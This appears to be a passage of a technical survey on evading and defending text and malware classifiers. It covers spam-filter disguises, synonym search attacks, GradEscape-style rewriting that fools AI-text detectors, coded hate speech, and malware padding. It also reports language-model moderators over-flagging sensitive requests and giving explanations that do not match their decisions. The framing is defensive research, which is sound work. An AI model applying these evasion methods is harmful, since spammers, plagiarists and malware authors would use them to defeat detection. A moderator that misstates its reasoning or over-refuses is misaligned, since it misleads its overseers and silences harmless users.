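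The next step removes anything the recipient can't see, including the hidden padding described earlier. Attackers also hide text inside words. In a phishing campaign from July 2021, Microsoft found keywords split up by letters with a font size of zero. It lists eight ways of writing a zero size, so a filter should calculate the displayed size instead of searching for one of these codes. When the filter removes the hidden letters, it must close the gaps they leave, because "pass word" is nearly as good a disguise as the original. It also has to apply reordering and backspace characters as the recipient's program does. This step can delete useful text, such as image descriptions that screen readers read aloud. Developers can test it by asking people to type what they see in a sample of messages and comparing that with the output.

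Unicode's compatibility forms replace variants of a character with the plain one. The usual choice, NFKC, repairs the wide "Ｆ" in the table, circled letters and the bold mathematical alphabets. It also turns "10²" into "102", which matters little for spam but could matter for a filter that examines prices or formulas. It does not turn a Cyrillic letter into a Latin one, because the two are separate letters, not variants. When Creanga and Dinu applied it to their disguised texts, 41% still evaded the detector, the same share as before. The test for this step is a list of variants with their expected outputs, plus some homoglyphs from other alphabets that should stay unchanged.

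Testers can also check all the steps together by running the finished output through the whole procedure again, which should change nothing. For example, if an invisible character separates a letter from its accent, NFKC can't combine the two, and the procedure strips the invisible character only afterward. A second run would combine the letter and accent, which shows that the procedure needs to apply NFKC again after stripping.

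### Three flags and the scripts that need joiners

Some invisible characters have legitimate uses, so stripping them can damage ordinary text. Microsoft's first signature looked for any tag character and kept matching legitimate mail that contained the flag of England, Scotland or Wales. Unicode has no single code point for any of these flags. The Welsh one is a plain black flag followed by five tag letters that spell "gbwls" and a tag that marks the end. A filter that strips all tag characters turns all three flags into the same black flag, and a filter that blocks messages with tag characters also blocks legitimate messages that contain these flags.

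The remedy is to exempt these three exact sequences and nothing else. If the filter exempts every message that contains a flag, a spammer only has to add one. Four cases test the rule:

| Input | Correct output | Suspicious tags counted |
|---|---|---|
| `fun⟨tag⟩ding` | `funding` | 1 |
| Welsh flag | Welsh flag | 0 |
| Welsh flag and `fun⟨tag⟩ding` | Welsh flag and `funding` | 1 |
| Black flag and tag letters spelling "loan" | Black flag | 4 |

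Tests should also place invisible characters at the beginning, middle and end of words. Dilworth notes that many programs clean only the ends of a string, so an invisible character after the first letter is not removed.

Joining characters are harder to undo because ordinary text also uses them. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) explains that the zero-width non-joiner keeps apart two characters that a font would otherwise join. Persian uses it inside many ordinary words, for instance between a verb and its prefix. Without it, the letters join and Persian readers consider the spelling wrong. Several Indian scripts use it or its opposite, the zero-width joiner, to choose between forms of a letter. The joiner also combines emojis, for example turning a woman and a laptop into a woman at work. Another invisible character, the zero-width space, can mark where words end in scripts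 that don't put visible spaces between words, such as Khmer.

A filter can keep these characters between letters of scripts that need them and remove them everywhere else, for example between two Latin letters. That protects Persian text but lets a spammer who writes in Persian go on using the disguise. Alternatively, the filter can remove them all from the classifier's copy. The classifier doesn't need text that looks right to a Persian reader, provided its training data has been processed the same way. However, words that differ only by a joiner become identical, and a tokeniser trained on correctly spelled Persian may split the altered words into rarer fragments. The second method is safer against evasion, but its effect on harmless mail needs to be measured separately for each language, because even a large rise in false positives for a small group of users would barely change the average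 over all mail.

### Tables of look-alikes

A table of homoglyphs can reverse character substitutions that NFKC leaves unchanged. When Creanga and Dinu replaced common look-alikes with their Latin counterparts before tokenisation, evasion fell from 41% to 2%. Few defences that are this easy to implement are as effective for a classifier that handles only English.

The test used only English texts, so it did not measure how the table affects other languages. For example, the table turns the Russian word "сор" (litter), whose three Cyrillic letters all look Latin, into "cop". A filter can avoid much of this damage by mapping letters only in words that mix alphabets or in messages that are otherwise entirely Latin.

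The defender must also choose how many characters the table covers. The Unicode Consortium publishes one list of characters that are meant to look the same and another of characters that people commonly confuse. The second list catches more disguises but also alters more legitimate text. Latin letters can also resemble one another. Boucher and colleagues mention that "rn" looks like "m" in many fonts, but a filter that replaced it everywhere would turn "modern" into "modem". Similarly, "0" stands for "o" in "l0an" but not in a telephone number. Replacing digits only when they fall between letters solves most such cases, though it still damages some product codes.

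A tester should disguise messages with look-alikes that are missing from the table as well as with those it contains. Otherwise the test only confirms that the program can look up characters in the table. The most useful sample of harmless text is mail from people who write in two alphabets. A table of letters also can't repair a Chinese character that someone has written as its component parts, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

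### Correcting the spelling

The remaining disguises are visible misspellings. Ordinary spell-checkers are designed to correct accidental mistakes, but an attacker looks for the misspellings they handle worst. Pruthi and colleagues trained a word recogniser to run before the classifier. For each word, it receives the first letter, the last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between, so swapping two inner letters does not change the input. A neural network then uses the rest of the sentence to predict the intended word from a vocabulary of 10,000.

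The researchers tried three fallbacks for words the recogniser couldn't identify: leaving the word unchanged, passing it to a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, and replacing it with the neutral word "a". The table compares these with After the Deadline, the best free spell-checker they found. The error rate is the share of words each program got wrong in heavily misspelled reviews, and the other columns show BERT's accuracy on film reviews.

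| Defence | Word error rate | No attack | One character changed | Two characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Spell-checker | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser with larger second model | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

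The most accurate recogniser was not the best defence. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by what they call sensitivity. It is the average of $u/n$ over many sentences, where $n$ is the number of misspelled versions made of a sentence and $u$ is the number of different inputs the classifier receives from them after correction. When sensitivity is low, an attacker can produce fewer different inputs and so has fewer chances of finding one that works. For models that read characters or fragments, sensitivity was 30.3% if unknown words stayed unchanged, 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% with the neutral word.

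When Pruthi and colleagues used the neutral word in a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same, accuracy without an attack fell from 89% to 84%, because the recogniser replaced correctly spelled names. The neutral word also looks like a poor choice for a spam filter. If an attacker misspells "loan" so badly that the recogniser can't identify it, the filter helps the attacker by replacing a word that suggests spam with a harmless one. A special marker for "unrecognised word" would keep sensitivity just as low and let the classifier learn that a message with many unrecognised words is suspicious. Pruthi and colleagues did not test such a marker, so a designer would have to measure whether it increases false positives on names and slang.

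A year later, *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) showed the limits of the method with a harder test, in which the attacker could make one edit in every word instead of one or two in the whole sentence. Under this rule, even the four words "the movie was miserable" have 431,842,320 possible versions. Across six language tasks, BERT with the word recogniser averaged 78.2% accuracy without an attack and 35.3% under a limited search for misspellings that caused errors. A more thorough search could have lowered the second figure but not raised it.

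### Giving similar words the same code

A corrector has to guess which word the writer meant, and an attacker can exploit wrong guesses. Jones and colleagues avoid the guess by grouping words that a typing error could confuse and giving each group one code. For example, "aut" could be a misspelling of "at" or "aunt", but if those two words share a code, it doesn't matter which one the writer meant. The classifier trains on these codes and never receives the original words.

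The encoding has two conflicting aims. Stability means that all misspellings of a sentence lead to the same code or to very few, and fidelity means that different sentences keep different codes. If every word had the same code, stability would be perfect, but the classifier could not tell sentences apart. The method starts with the 100,000 most frequent English words and merges groups step by step for as long as a weighted sum of stability and fidelity improves. Common words mostly keep their own codes, while rare words share one with a common neighbour. For example, "at" and "about" keep separate codes, although both share possible misspellings with the rare word "abet".

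Let $\alpha$ be the function that turns a sentence into codes, $g$ the classifier and $B(x)$ the set of permitted misspellings of sentence $x$. The system withstands every misspelling of a correctly classified sentence if

$$g(\alpha(\tilde x))=g(\alpha(x))\quad\text{for all }\tilde x\in B(x)$$

$B(x)$ is usually far too large to check member by member, but its members lead to so few different codes that a program can try every code. For 66% of the film-review sentences, all permitted misspellings led to the same code. Trying every code gives an exact result for the permitted misspellings, whereas a search can miss some.

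BERT with these codes got 71.3% right under the worst permitted misspellings, averaged over the six tasks. Without an attack it got 76.1%, compared with 86.2% for ordinary BERT, which fell to 6.6% under the limited search. If attackers alter a share $a$ of the inputs, the codes come out ahead when

$$0.761(1-a)+0.713a>0.862(1-a)+0.066a$$

which holds once $a$ exceeds about 13.5%. Against the word recogniser, the same calculation gives 5.5%. These are averages over tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and none of them is spam filtering. A filter's owner should check how much of the lost accuracy consists of false positives, since the codes also blur harmless mail, and there is far more of it.

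The guarantee covers only one inserted, deleted or replaced letter per word, or one swap of neighbouring letters, with the first and last characters fixed. It does not cover invisible characters or "0" in place of "o". Unless the filter has already removed these disguises, the word matches nothing in the vocabulary and gets the code for unknown words. Spelling correction and shared codes should therefore come at the end of the procedure.

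### Reading a picture of the text

A filter can render the message as an image and extract the text with optical character recognition (OCR), instead of cleaning each kind of character separately. Invisible characters and hidden text don't appear in the image, reordered text appears in the order the recipient sees, and a Cyrillic "а" in an English word will probably be read as a Latin one. Microsoft uses this method as one part of its filter. OCR doesn't fix visible misspellings, so the filter still has to correct them afterward.

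OCR also introduces errors, especially with small print, unusual fonts and mixed languages. To save computing time, a busy mail provider may want to use it only on messages that the cleaning steps changed or whose score is near the threshold. The provider can test OCR by comparing the classifier's false-positive rate on harmless mail with and without it, measuring the time per message, and then running it on the disguised messages that got past the other steps.

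Filters should also strip invisible characters from the OCR output. *Invisible Threats* (2023) describes an attack in which someone tampers with the OCR model so that certain marks in an image make it add invisible characters to the text. This attack is unlikely against most filters because it requires access to the model's training, but stripping the characters a second time takes almost no compute.

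### When the disguise is evidence

Before a filter cleans a message, it should record the characters it will remove, because hardly anyone puts a tag character inside "funding" by accident. Microsoft recommends treating such characters as a strong warning sign, and ActiveCampaign says it already counts heavy use of invisible characters against a sender. Disguising the word then leaves the spammer worse off, because the cleaned word adds as much to the spam score as the plain one would, and the hidden characters are further evidence of spam.

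How strongly a trace indicates phishing depends on how many honest and dishonest senders leave it. According to Microsoft, the matches before 9 February, excluding the flags, were mostly harmless and came from mail-security software, mailbox providers and researchers forwarding or testing messages with tag characters. A filter that blocked every match on 8 February would have stopped up to 21,000 messages, nearly all legitimate. During the campaign, which began the next day, about 96% of matches were phishing. Because this proportion can change so quickly, a designer should give the classifier the trace as one feature among others and retrain it regularly, instead of writing a permanent rule to block the trace.

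A character's position is often a better sign of disguise than the character itself. A soft hyphen is an invisible character that marks where a program may split a long word at the end of a line, and many legitimate messages contain some. In the phishing mail that Microsoft described in 2021, the senders put one between every two letters of a heading. A useful feature would count soft hyphens where dictionaries don't divide the word. Similarly, a Cyrillic letter is normal in a Russian sentence but suspicious in the middle of an English word.

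Even homoglyphs can have an honest use. Dilworth proposes them as a privacy tool, to stop software from identifying people by their writing style. Misspellings are weaker evidence of bad intent because people make them all the time, and a classifier that learns to count them against a message may flag more harmless mail from children, second-language writers and people with dyslexia. A tester can check for this by comparing false-positive rates on carefully edited and unedited messages.

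## Synonyms, paraphrase and coded language

Normalisation can turn "l0an" back into "loan" because the original word is still recognisable. If a sender writes "cash advance" instead, normalisation leaves the message unchanged because every word is correctly spelled and every character is what it appears to be.

Jones and colleagues gave a shared code to words that a typing error could confuse. Extending this normalisation from spelling to meaning, by giving "loan", "advance" and "credit" one code, would make harmless messages containing these words look like spam, because "advance" also means progress and "credit" also means praise. The table of codes would also have to cover whole sentences, because "We can put 50,000 dollars in your account by Friday" offers a loan without using any of the three words.

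### How a program searches for synonyms

Researchers usually test for this weakness with a search program. It ranks the words of a message by their effect on the classifier's score, proposes replacements, discards those that change the meaning, and stops when the classifier assigns the message to a different class. The best-known example is TextFooler, from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019), which requires access to the classifier's scores but no knowledge of how the classifier works.

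If $s(x)$ is the score of message $x$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the message without word $i$, the importance of that word is

$$I_i=s(x)-s(x_{\setminus i})$$

TextFooler skips very common words such as "the" and takes the others in decreasing order of importance. For each word, it does the following:

1. It collects up to 50 candidate synonyms, using word vectors (lists of numbers) that lie close together for synonyms and far apart for antonyms.
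2. It drops candidates that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and drops it if a second program rates the new sentence as too different in meaning.
4. It submits the surviving versions to the classifier. If any of them changes the class, it keeps the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the version with the lowest score and moves on to the next word.

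The invented spam filter from the discussion of good words shows how this can go wrong. It has a bias of −1.0 and blocks any message that scores 0 or more.

| Replacement | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | guaranteed loan offer | 3.3 |
| "loan" (+2.0) becomes "advance" (+0.3) | guaranteed advance offer | 1.6 |
| "guaranteed" (+1.5) becomes "assured" (+0.2) | assured advance offer | 0.3 |
| "offer" (+0.8) becomes "proposal" (−0.2) | assured advance proposal | −0.7 |

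The message now passes. Each replacement is defensible on its own, but few readers would recognise an "assured advance proposal" as a loan.

Jin and colleagues attacked three kinds of neural network with 1,000 texts from each of five collections. These are the results for BERT:

| Texts | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
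| Sentences from film reviews | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| News items, by topic | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp business reviews | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB film reviews | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Real and fake news articles | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

The last row is the closest to what a filter does. The attacker had to change about 100 words in an average article and submit thousands of versions of it.

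Later work found that many of the replacements were not really synonyms, which is why the success rate fell sharply when Morris and colleagues enforced stricter limits. In one of their examples, TextFooler changed a review's praise for "great character interaction" to "gargantuan character interaction". It is also uncertain how similar TextFooler required a word and its replacement to be. On a scale where 1 means identical vectors, Jin and colleagues give the minimum as 0.7, while Morris and colleagues give it as 0.5.

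In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), paid judges assessed individual word replacements from several attack programs, with and without the surrounding text. They generally disagreed that the new word preserved the meaning. The paper also found that a high automatic similarity score did not guarantee similar meaning, so the check in step 3 is weak.

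These findings cast doubt on the published success rates more than on the threat itself. Some replacements are valid. In a review that told readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, changing "film" to "films" switched BERT's classification from negative to positive. People can also find replacements without a program. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), volunteers who had to preserve the meaning produced disguises about as good as the programs' but needed only a handful of queries. According to *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022), people tend to pick the words that most affect the score, and their replacements are closer in meaning to the original words than those of all but one of the programs tested. A query limit that stops TextFooler may therefore not stop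 a patient person.

### Four kinds of change to spam

Most of this research used reviews and news, but *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) used e-mail. It compared changes to letters, words, sentences and whole messages. The researchers trained five neural networks from scratch and adapted a sixth, DistilBERT, already trained on a large amount of general text. The results below come from the Enron collection, which has 17,171 spam and 16,545 legitimate messages.

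To choose which words to attack, Hotoğlu and colleagues submitted each word on its own to one of the networks, an LSTM (a network that processes words in order), and recorded its spam score. This takes one query per word, and they used the same scores against all six filters. They selected 3% of the words and, for the letter attacks, changed 30% of the letters in each. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

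| Filter | No change | Letters inserted | Words made unrecognisable | Synonyms | Legitimate sentence added to spam | New messages by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.6 | 64.4 | 55.4 | 96.3 | 98.4 | 45.6 |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1 | 79.9 | 76.3 | 97.4 | 95.9 | 39.8 |
| Dense network | 98.4 | 79.4 | 81.1 | 96.8 | 91.2 | 32.2 |
| Convolutional network | 98.9 | 77.1 | 88.8 | 97.1 | 59.3 | 39.5 |
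| Transformer | 97.2 | 85.4 | 85.6 | 96.6 | 96.3 | 39.6 |
| DistilBERT | 97.3 | 63.7 | 55.4 | 93.8 | 92.2 | 71.0 |

Synonyms seemed almost harmless here, but the attack was much weaker than TextFooler's. The program did not test several candidates against the filter and keep the best, and many of the selected words had no synonym. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well synonyms would work for a sender who can try again.

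The large drops in accuracy are hard to interpret for another reason. Hotoğlu and colleagues altered legitimate mail as well as spam, so the accuracy figures combine missed spam with legitimate mail flagged as spam. They attribute the drops mostly to missed spam. But their recall figures (the share of spam caught) are correct only if two column headings in the error table were swapped. In that case, the filters still caught nearly all the spam but wrongly flagged legitimate mail. The convolutional network's 59.3% is also doubtful, because they write that all six filters resisted added legitimate sentences. The table shows that these filters are fragile, but not how much more spam would get through.

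The last column tests the filters on new messages rather than disguised copies of spam they had caught. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote 500 spam and 500 legitimate messages. Five filters caught only 5.6% to 7.6% of this spam, and their overall accuracy was below the 50% that a filter would score by passing everything. DistilBERT caught 98% of the spam, but its 71% accuracy means it also flagged 56% of the legitimate messages. Part of the failure probably comes from old training data, since the Enron collection dates from 2006. An ordinary test on recent mail would have revealed this problem without any attacker.

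### Rewriting text to hide its origin

A reworded spam advertisement must still make an offer, and the offer may give it away. Someone passing off machine-written text as their own has more freedom. The detector relies on traces of how the text was produced, which have little to do with what it says, so the writer can change nearly all the wording without losing anything they need. A program's paraphrase of machine-written text is still machine-written, so it is a false negative if it passes.

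Most detectors are one of two types. Some are language models, such as RoBERTa, that developers train further on examples of human and machine writing. Others use statistics, mainly how predictable each word is to a language model, because words in machine writing tend to be more predictable than those in human writing.

Developers of many detectors of AI-generated text claim an accuracy of 99% or more. To test such claims, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, ran eight open and four closed detectors on a shared collection of over 6 million texts from 11 language models, with 8 subject areas and 11 kinds of alteration. The detectors were easily fooled by alterations, different settings for the model's random choice of words, and texts from models absent from their training data. RAID's models, which include an early version of GPT-4, are now old, so the collection provides only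 weak evidence about current ones.

The alterations in RAID are fixed in advance. Meng, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *GradEscape*, instead trained a rewriting model against a particular detector. Whole words provide no gradient to follow, but at each position in the text the rewriting model first calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. During training, GradEscape gives the detector the average of all the token vectors, weighted by these probabilities, and this average changes smoothly. The rewriting model then learns to minimise

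$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{words}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{meaning}}+(1-\alpha-\beta)\,\mathcal L_{\text{detector}}$$

The first two terms grow as the output departs from the original wording and meaning, and the third grows with the detector's confidence that the output is machine-written. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ reflect how much the attacker is willing to change.

Before the attack, the detectors missed fewer than 2% of machine-written texts. Changing a few words got nearly all the texts in GROVER, a collection of news articles, past the detectors. Texts in HC3, a collection of answers to questions, needed more thorough rewriting. An attacker who can't see the detector's internals can submit 2,000 texts, train a copy on its yes-or-no answers and attack the copy. This worked about 90% as well as an attack with full knowledge of the detector. Against two commercial detectors,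 45% to 79% of the texts passed, depending on the detector and the collection, after about ten dollars' worth of queries. One of the two companies has since introduced stronger detectors.

Meng and colleagues found that TextFooler needed 500 to 700 queries per text. GradEscape needs queries only during training and can then rewrite any number of texts. The rewritten texts are less fluent. In every test on commercial detectors, their perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model) at least doubled. A teacher reading a rewritten essay might notice, although the unpredictable wording may also help the essay pass as human-written to a detector.

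A newer detector tries to find traces that survive rewriting. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *WAVEDETECT*, use a small language model to calculate the probability $p_t$ of each token given the tokens before it. They treat this sequence as a signal, like a sound recording, and compare it with short waves $\psi$ of different widths $s$ at every position $\tau$:

$$W(s,\tau)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}\int p(t)\,\psi^{*}\!\left(\frac{t-\tau}{s}\right)dt$$

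The result is a map of where the signal fluctuates quickly and where slowly, and an image classifier decides from the map whether a person wrote the text. Liu and colleagues expect human writing to produce irregular short spikes and machine writing a smoother rhythm. They trained two versions, one on all of RAID's training texts and one without the altered or randomly sampled texts, and compared them with older detectors on texts from RAID that they had held back:

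| Detector | Area under the ROC curve | Machine-written texts caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| WaveDetect, all training texts | 0.979 | 54.7% |
| WaveDetect, reduced training texts | 0.836 | 7.8% |
| Binoculars | 0.841 | 35.8% |
| RADAR | 0.828 | 0.9% |
| RoBERTa | 0.602 | 4.5% |

Binoculars compares how predictable a text is to two language models and needs no training examples. Its area under the curve was level with that of the reduced version of WaveDetect, but it caught more than four times as many texts at the threshold that matters for accusing a student.

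Comparing the two versions suggests that most of WaveDetect's lead comes from its training data. The full version had trained on the same 11 kinds of alteration that the test used, while the older detectors had not. The reduced version did noticeably worse on look-alike letters and invisible spaces. The full version's performance dropped most on paraphrased texts, some of which it could not tell apart from human writing. The threshold may be imprecise because the test texts came from only 100 prompts.

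Training on altered texts had mixed effects elsewhere. It lowered the area under the curve from 0.854 to 0.815 on text from several versions of GPT-4o, but raised it from 0.826 to 0.956 on medical and legal texts.

None of these tests included an attacker targeting WaveDetect specifically. Every step of the detector is differentiable, because its training requires gradients, so someone with a copy could probably use GradEscape's method to train a rewriting model to evade it.

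### Three defences against rewriting

Meng and colleagues also tested defences, the first of which has a language model rewrite every text before the detector receives it, both in training and in use. Because every text passes through the same model, differences in style largely disappear, as do the attacker's small changes. The defence cut evasion to below 20% on the GROVER collection and below 10% on the other three, except for GradEscape's attack on the GPA collection.

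The price is in false positives. These are the error rates on undisguised texts, with and without rewriting:

| Collection | False positives, no rewriting | False positives, rewriting | Misses, no rewriting | Misses, rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROVER | 14.8% | 64.3% | 1.6% | 13.1% |
| HC3 | 0.6% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| GPTWiki | 3.4% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| GPA | 1.2% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

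Meng and colleagues call the loss of detection quality subtle, which is true of accuracy on three of the collections. But on HC3 the detector would wrongly flag one human writer in ten instead of one in 170. This is to be expected, because rewriting removes much of the evidence that a person wrote the text. On GROVER, the low evasion rate is weak evidence that the defence works, because the detector labels nearly two-thirds of human articles as machine-written. The defence caused little loss of detection quality only on GPA, the one collection where GradEscape still worked. A fair comparison would have required resetting the threshold to the same false-positive rate before measuring evasion.

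They argue that rewriting also works against an attacker who knows about it, because the gradient cannot pass through the rewriting step. This argument applies only to attacks that need that gradient. An attacker could still train a copy of the whole system on its answers, as GradEscape does with closed detectors.

The second defence is adversarial training, in which the developer adds disguised texts to the training data with the correct label. It needed more than 100 such texts to outperform rewriting. On GROVER, 200 texts from one trained GradEscape model reduced that model's evasion rate to 11%. When Meng and colleagues switched to another GradEscape model that differed only through randomness in training, the evasion rate rose to 71%, apparently because the detector had learned patterns specific to the first model.

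Combining detectors helped least; averaging the scores of three different models roughly halved evasion on HC3. The models were trained on the same texts, so they probably relied on the same differences in style and had the same weaknesses. Combined detectors should therefore differ in training data as well as model type.

### Words with a private meaning

Synonyms mean roughly the same thing to everyone, but a coded word has a second meaning that only people who know the code understand. For example, members of a forum might call a religious minority "pigeons". The word is in ordinary dictionaries, but no list of synonyms links it to the minority, and a classifier's training data will contain it mostly in posts about birds.

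Average accuracy on a large collection of posts would hardly register this gap. A functional test set shows it directly. It consists of short messages that each check one ability, together with harmless messages that use the same words. A few cases for this code might be:

| Message | Where it appears | Correct class |
|---|---|---|
| "The pigeons should be driven out of town" | The forum | Harmful |
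| "The pigeons should be driven out of town" | A page about pest control | Harmless |
| "They call us pigeons and want us gone" | A post by a member of the minority | Harmless |
| "Pigeon and proud" | A post by a member of the minority | Harmless |
| "Love and blessings to all, but the pigeons must go" | The forum | Harmful |

The first two messages are identical, so a classifier that receives only the text must give them the same score and will get one of them wrong, however well it processes language. To classify both correctly, it needs context, such as the forum's name or the previous posts.

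The last message mixes abuse with friendly words, which work like the harmless padding in spam. Judging each sentence separately would not help here because the friendly words and the abuse are in the same sentence.

Adding the code word to a blocklist catches the abuse but also flags many people who use the word innocently. Suppose 1,000 posts a day across the platform mention pigeons and 50 of them are abusive. The rule would flag 950 harmless posts, or 19 for every abusive one. Inside the forum, most uses may be abusive, so the word should have a much higher weight there.

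### Language models as moderators

Language models may recognise codes that appear in their training data, and they can use context if the platform supplies it. A 2026 survey by Google researchers, summarised in Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection*, concludes that language models fill some of the gaps left by BERT and similar models, which recognised explicit slurs but were poor at detecting sarcasm and coded language. Coded hate speech is still difficult for language models too. Smaller classifiers that use a language model's internal representation of a post have sometimes detected implicit hate better than larger models that write out a verdict, and at lower cost.

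According to the survey, GPT-4 reaches an F1 score above 0.75 on standard tests of toxic language without any examples, which equals or exceeds people without special training. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of flagged posts that are really harmful, with recall $R$, the share of harmful posts caught:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A score of 0.75 could mean that the model misses a quarter of the abuse and that a quarter of the posts it flags are harmless. GPT-4 is now old, and the figure covers toxic language in general, so it does not show how well any model handles coded language. Wang and colleagues found that a simpler disguise, rewriting Chinese characters, can also fool newer models.

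Administrators can update some moderation models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, quickly by putting a new policy in the prompt instead of retraining. A moderator who discovers what "pigeons" means could add a sentence about it the same day, but someone has to discover the meaning first.

Large models are far too expensive to run on every post, so platforms send easy cases to a small model and only ambiguous ones to a large model. The small model can misclassify a coded post as clearly harmless, in which case the post never reaches the large model. Testers should run coded messages through the whole system, because testing the large model alone would miss this failure.

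A model that catches more coded abuse may also silence more harmless speakers. Members of the minority in the example use the word "pigeons" to report abuse or to joke about it, and a classifier that has learned only that the word is hateful will flag them. The survey cites high false-positive rates for GPT-4 and Llama 2 on requests that only touched on sensitive topics. Another study it covers, of over 1,200 identity groups, found that safety filters treated marginalised groups systematically differently. Help Net Security reports that language models can give explanations that do not match how they reached a decision, and that human moderators accept wrong explanations more often when they are fluent. Appealing to a person therefore protects users less if that person mainly reads the model's explanation.

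Some people use codes because a classifier has wrongly flagged them before. Someone writing about a friend's suicide may use "unalive" because they expect the word "suicide" to get the post removed. If the platform trains its classifier to treat "unalive" as "suicide", and the classifier still treats any mention of suicide as harmful, it will remove the post anyway. Before adding the code, the platform should measure false positives on the plain word, separately for support groups and other communities that use it often, and correct them.

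## Programs, web pages and images that must still work

A person can still work out what "unalive" means, but an attacker who changes the wrong byte of a malicious program may end up with a file that crashes. The attacker otherwise has more freedom than a spammer, because victims never look at the code of the programs they run. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that most guarantees against altered inputs hold only for small changes. That limit makes little sense for malware, because an attacker can double the size of a file without making it any less harmful, as long as every edit keeps the program working.

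### Reading a program and running it

Static features, one of the two kinds that malware detectors use, are taken from a file without running it. For an Android app, they include the permissions it requests, the system functions its code can call and the web addresses it contains. DREBIN, a well-known feature set from 2014, records only whether each such item is present. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) used training data that contained 1,461,078 different items.

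Dynamic features describe what a program does while it runs in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no damage. A typical one is the program's sequence of API calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or send data.

Static analysis is fast and needs little equipment, but attackers can compress or encrypt the harmful part of a program so that it becomes readable only when the program runs. Dynamic analysis can observe that part running, but it needs more equipment and time, and some malware behaves harmlessly if it detects a sandbox.

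An attacker can make harmless content outweigh harmful content in a static detector's score by adding text or code that the program never uses. The detector usually counts it along with everything else. As in a spam filter, features that measure proportions make this especially easy. EMBER, a standard feature set for Windows programs, includes the proportion of each character in a file's readable text. If a suspicious character makes up 200 of 10,000 characters, adding 90,000 characters of ordinary text lowers its share from 2% to 0.2% without removing any of the 200.

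An input size limit can also cause a detector to miss harmful code in a program. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, the harmful code sits near the end of a 100-megabyte program that is otherwise harmless. A detector that cuts off the end receives exactly the same data as it would for the harmless original.

Content that never runs does not appear in a sandbox recording, so an attacker who wants to change dynamic features has to make the program perform extra actions without disrupting its intended function. *Tarallo* (2025) reports that this is possible against a detector that uses API calls, though less effective than editing the recorded sequence directly. The best edited sequence may include functions that the malware has no access to, and a program does not always behave the same way each time it runs.

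### Borrowed code in Android malware

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their white-box attack using about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malware. They trained two detectors on a random two-thirds of the apps and tested on the rest. One was an ordinary linear SVM with DREBIN features, and the other was the hardened SVM by Demontis and colleagues, which limits the size of each weight. The attack added pieces of code from harmless apps to malware in such a way that the added code never ran.

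| | Ordinary SVM | Hardened SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Malware in the test | 5,952 | 5,952 |
| Caught before the attack | 5,330 (89.5%) | 4,108 (69.0%) |
| Altered apps built without an error | 89.5% | 80.4% |
| Built apps that passed the detector | 100% | 100% |
| Caught after the attack, if failed builds count as caught | about 9% | about 14% |

These figures are for an attack that aimed just past the threshold. When it aimed for a clearly harmless score, 85% and 73.3% of the builds worked, and again they all passed.

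The hardened SVM forced the attacker to add more features, but this took little extra effort because one piece of borrowed code brings many features with it. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds. Spreading weights evenly across features therefore looks like a stronger defence when testers count changed features than when they have to build the altered app.

It is less certain that the altered apps still did harm. Pierazzi and colleagues argued that the added code could not interfere because it never ran, and they checked that the apps installed and started. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) re-examined this attack and several others, and found that many altered apps failed to build or lost their intended behaviour, and that the usual checks missed this. Malicious code often works in the background, so an app can start normally even if the harmful part no longer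 works.

Scano and colleagues instead compare the system functions that the original and altered apps call while running. They were promoting a rival attack, so they had a reason to find fault with the older ones. But their own attack passed this stricter check and still achieved high evasion rates against four detectors with few queries. It also roughly halved detections on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many commercial antivirus products. The older success rates were probably too high, but working malware can still evade these detectors.

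A given file may have no variant that both works and evades the detector. *Phantomware* (2026) notes that developers who want to train detectors on altered malware therefore cannot count on getting a variant from every sample.

### Attacks on numbers and attacks on files

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, attacked a Windows detector that adapts to new malware using a small number of labelled samples. They tested it over five monthly updates and at three false-positive rates. One attack changed the feature values directly, and the other changed real program files while preserving their function. The table shows how much of the malware the detector still caught, taking the malware it caught before the attack as 100%:

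| Attack | What the attacker knows | No defence | Best defence against this attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| On feature values | Everything about the model | 0% | 96.8% |
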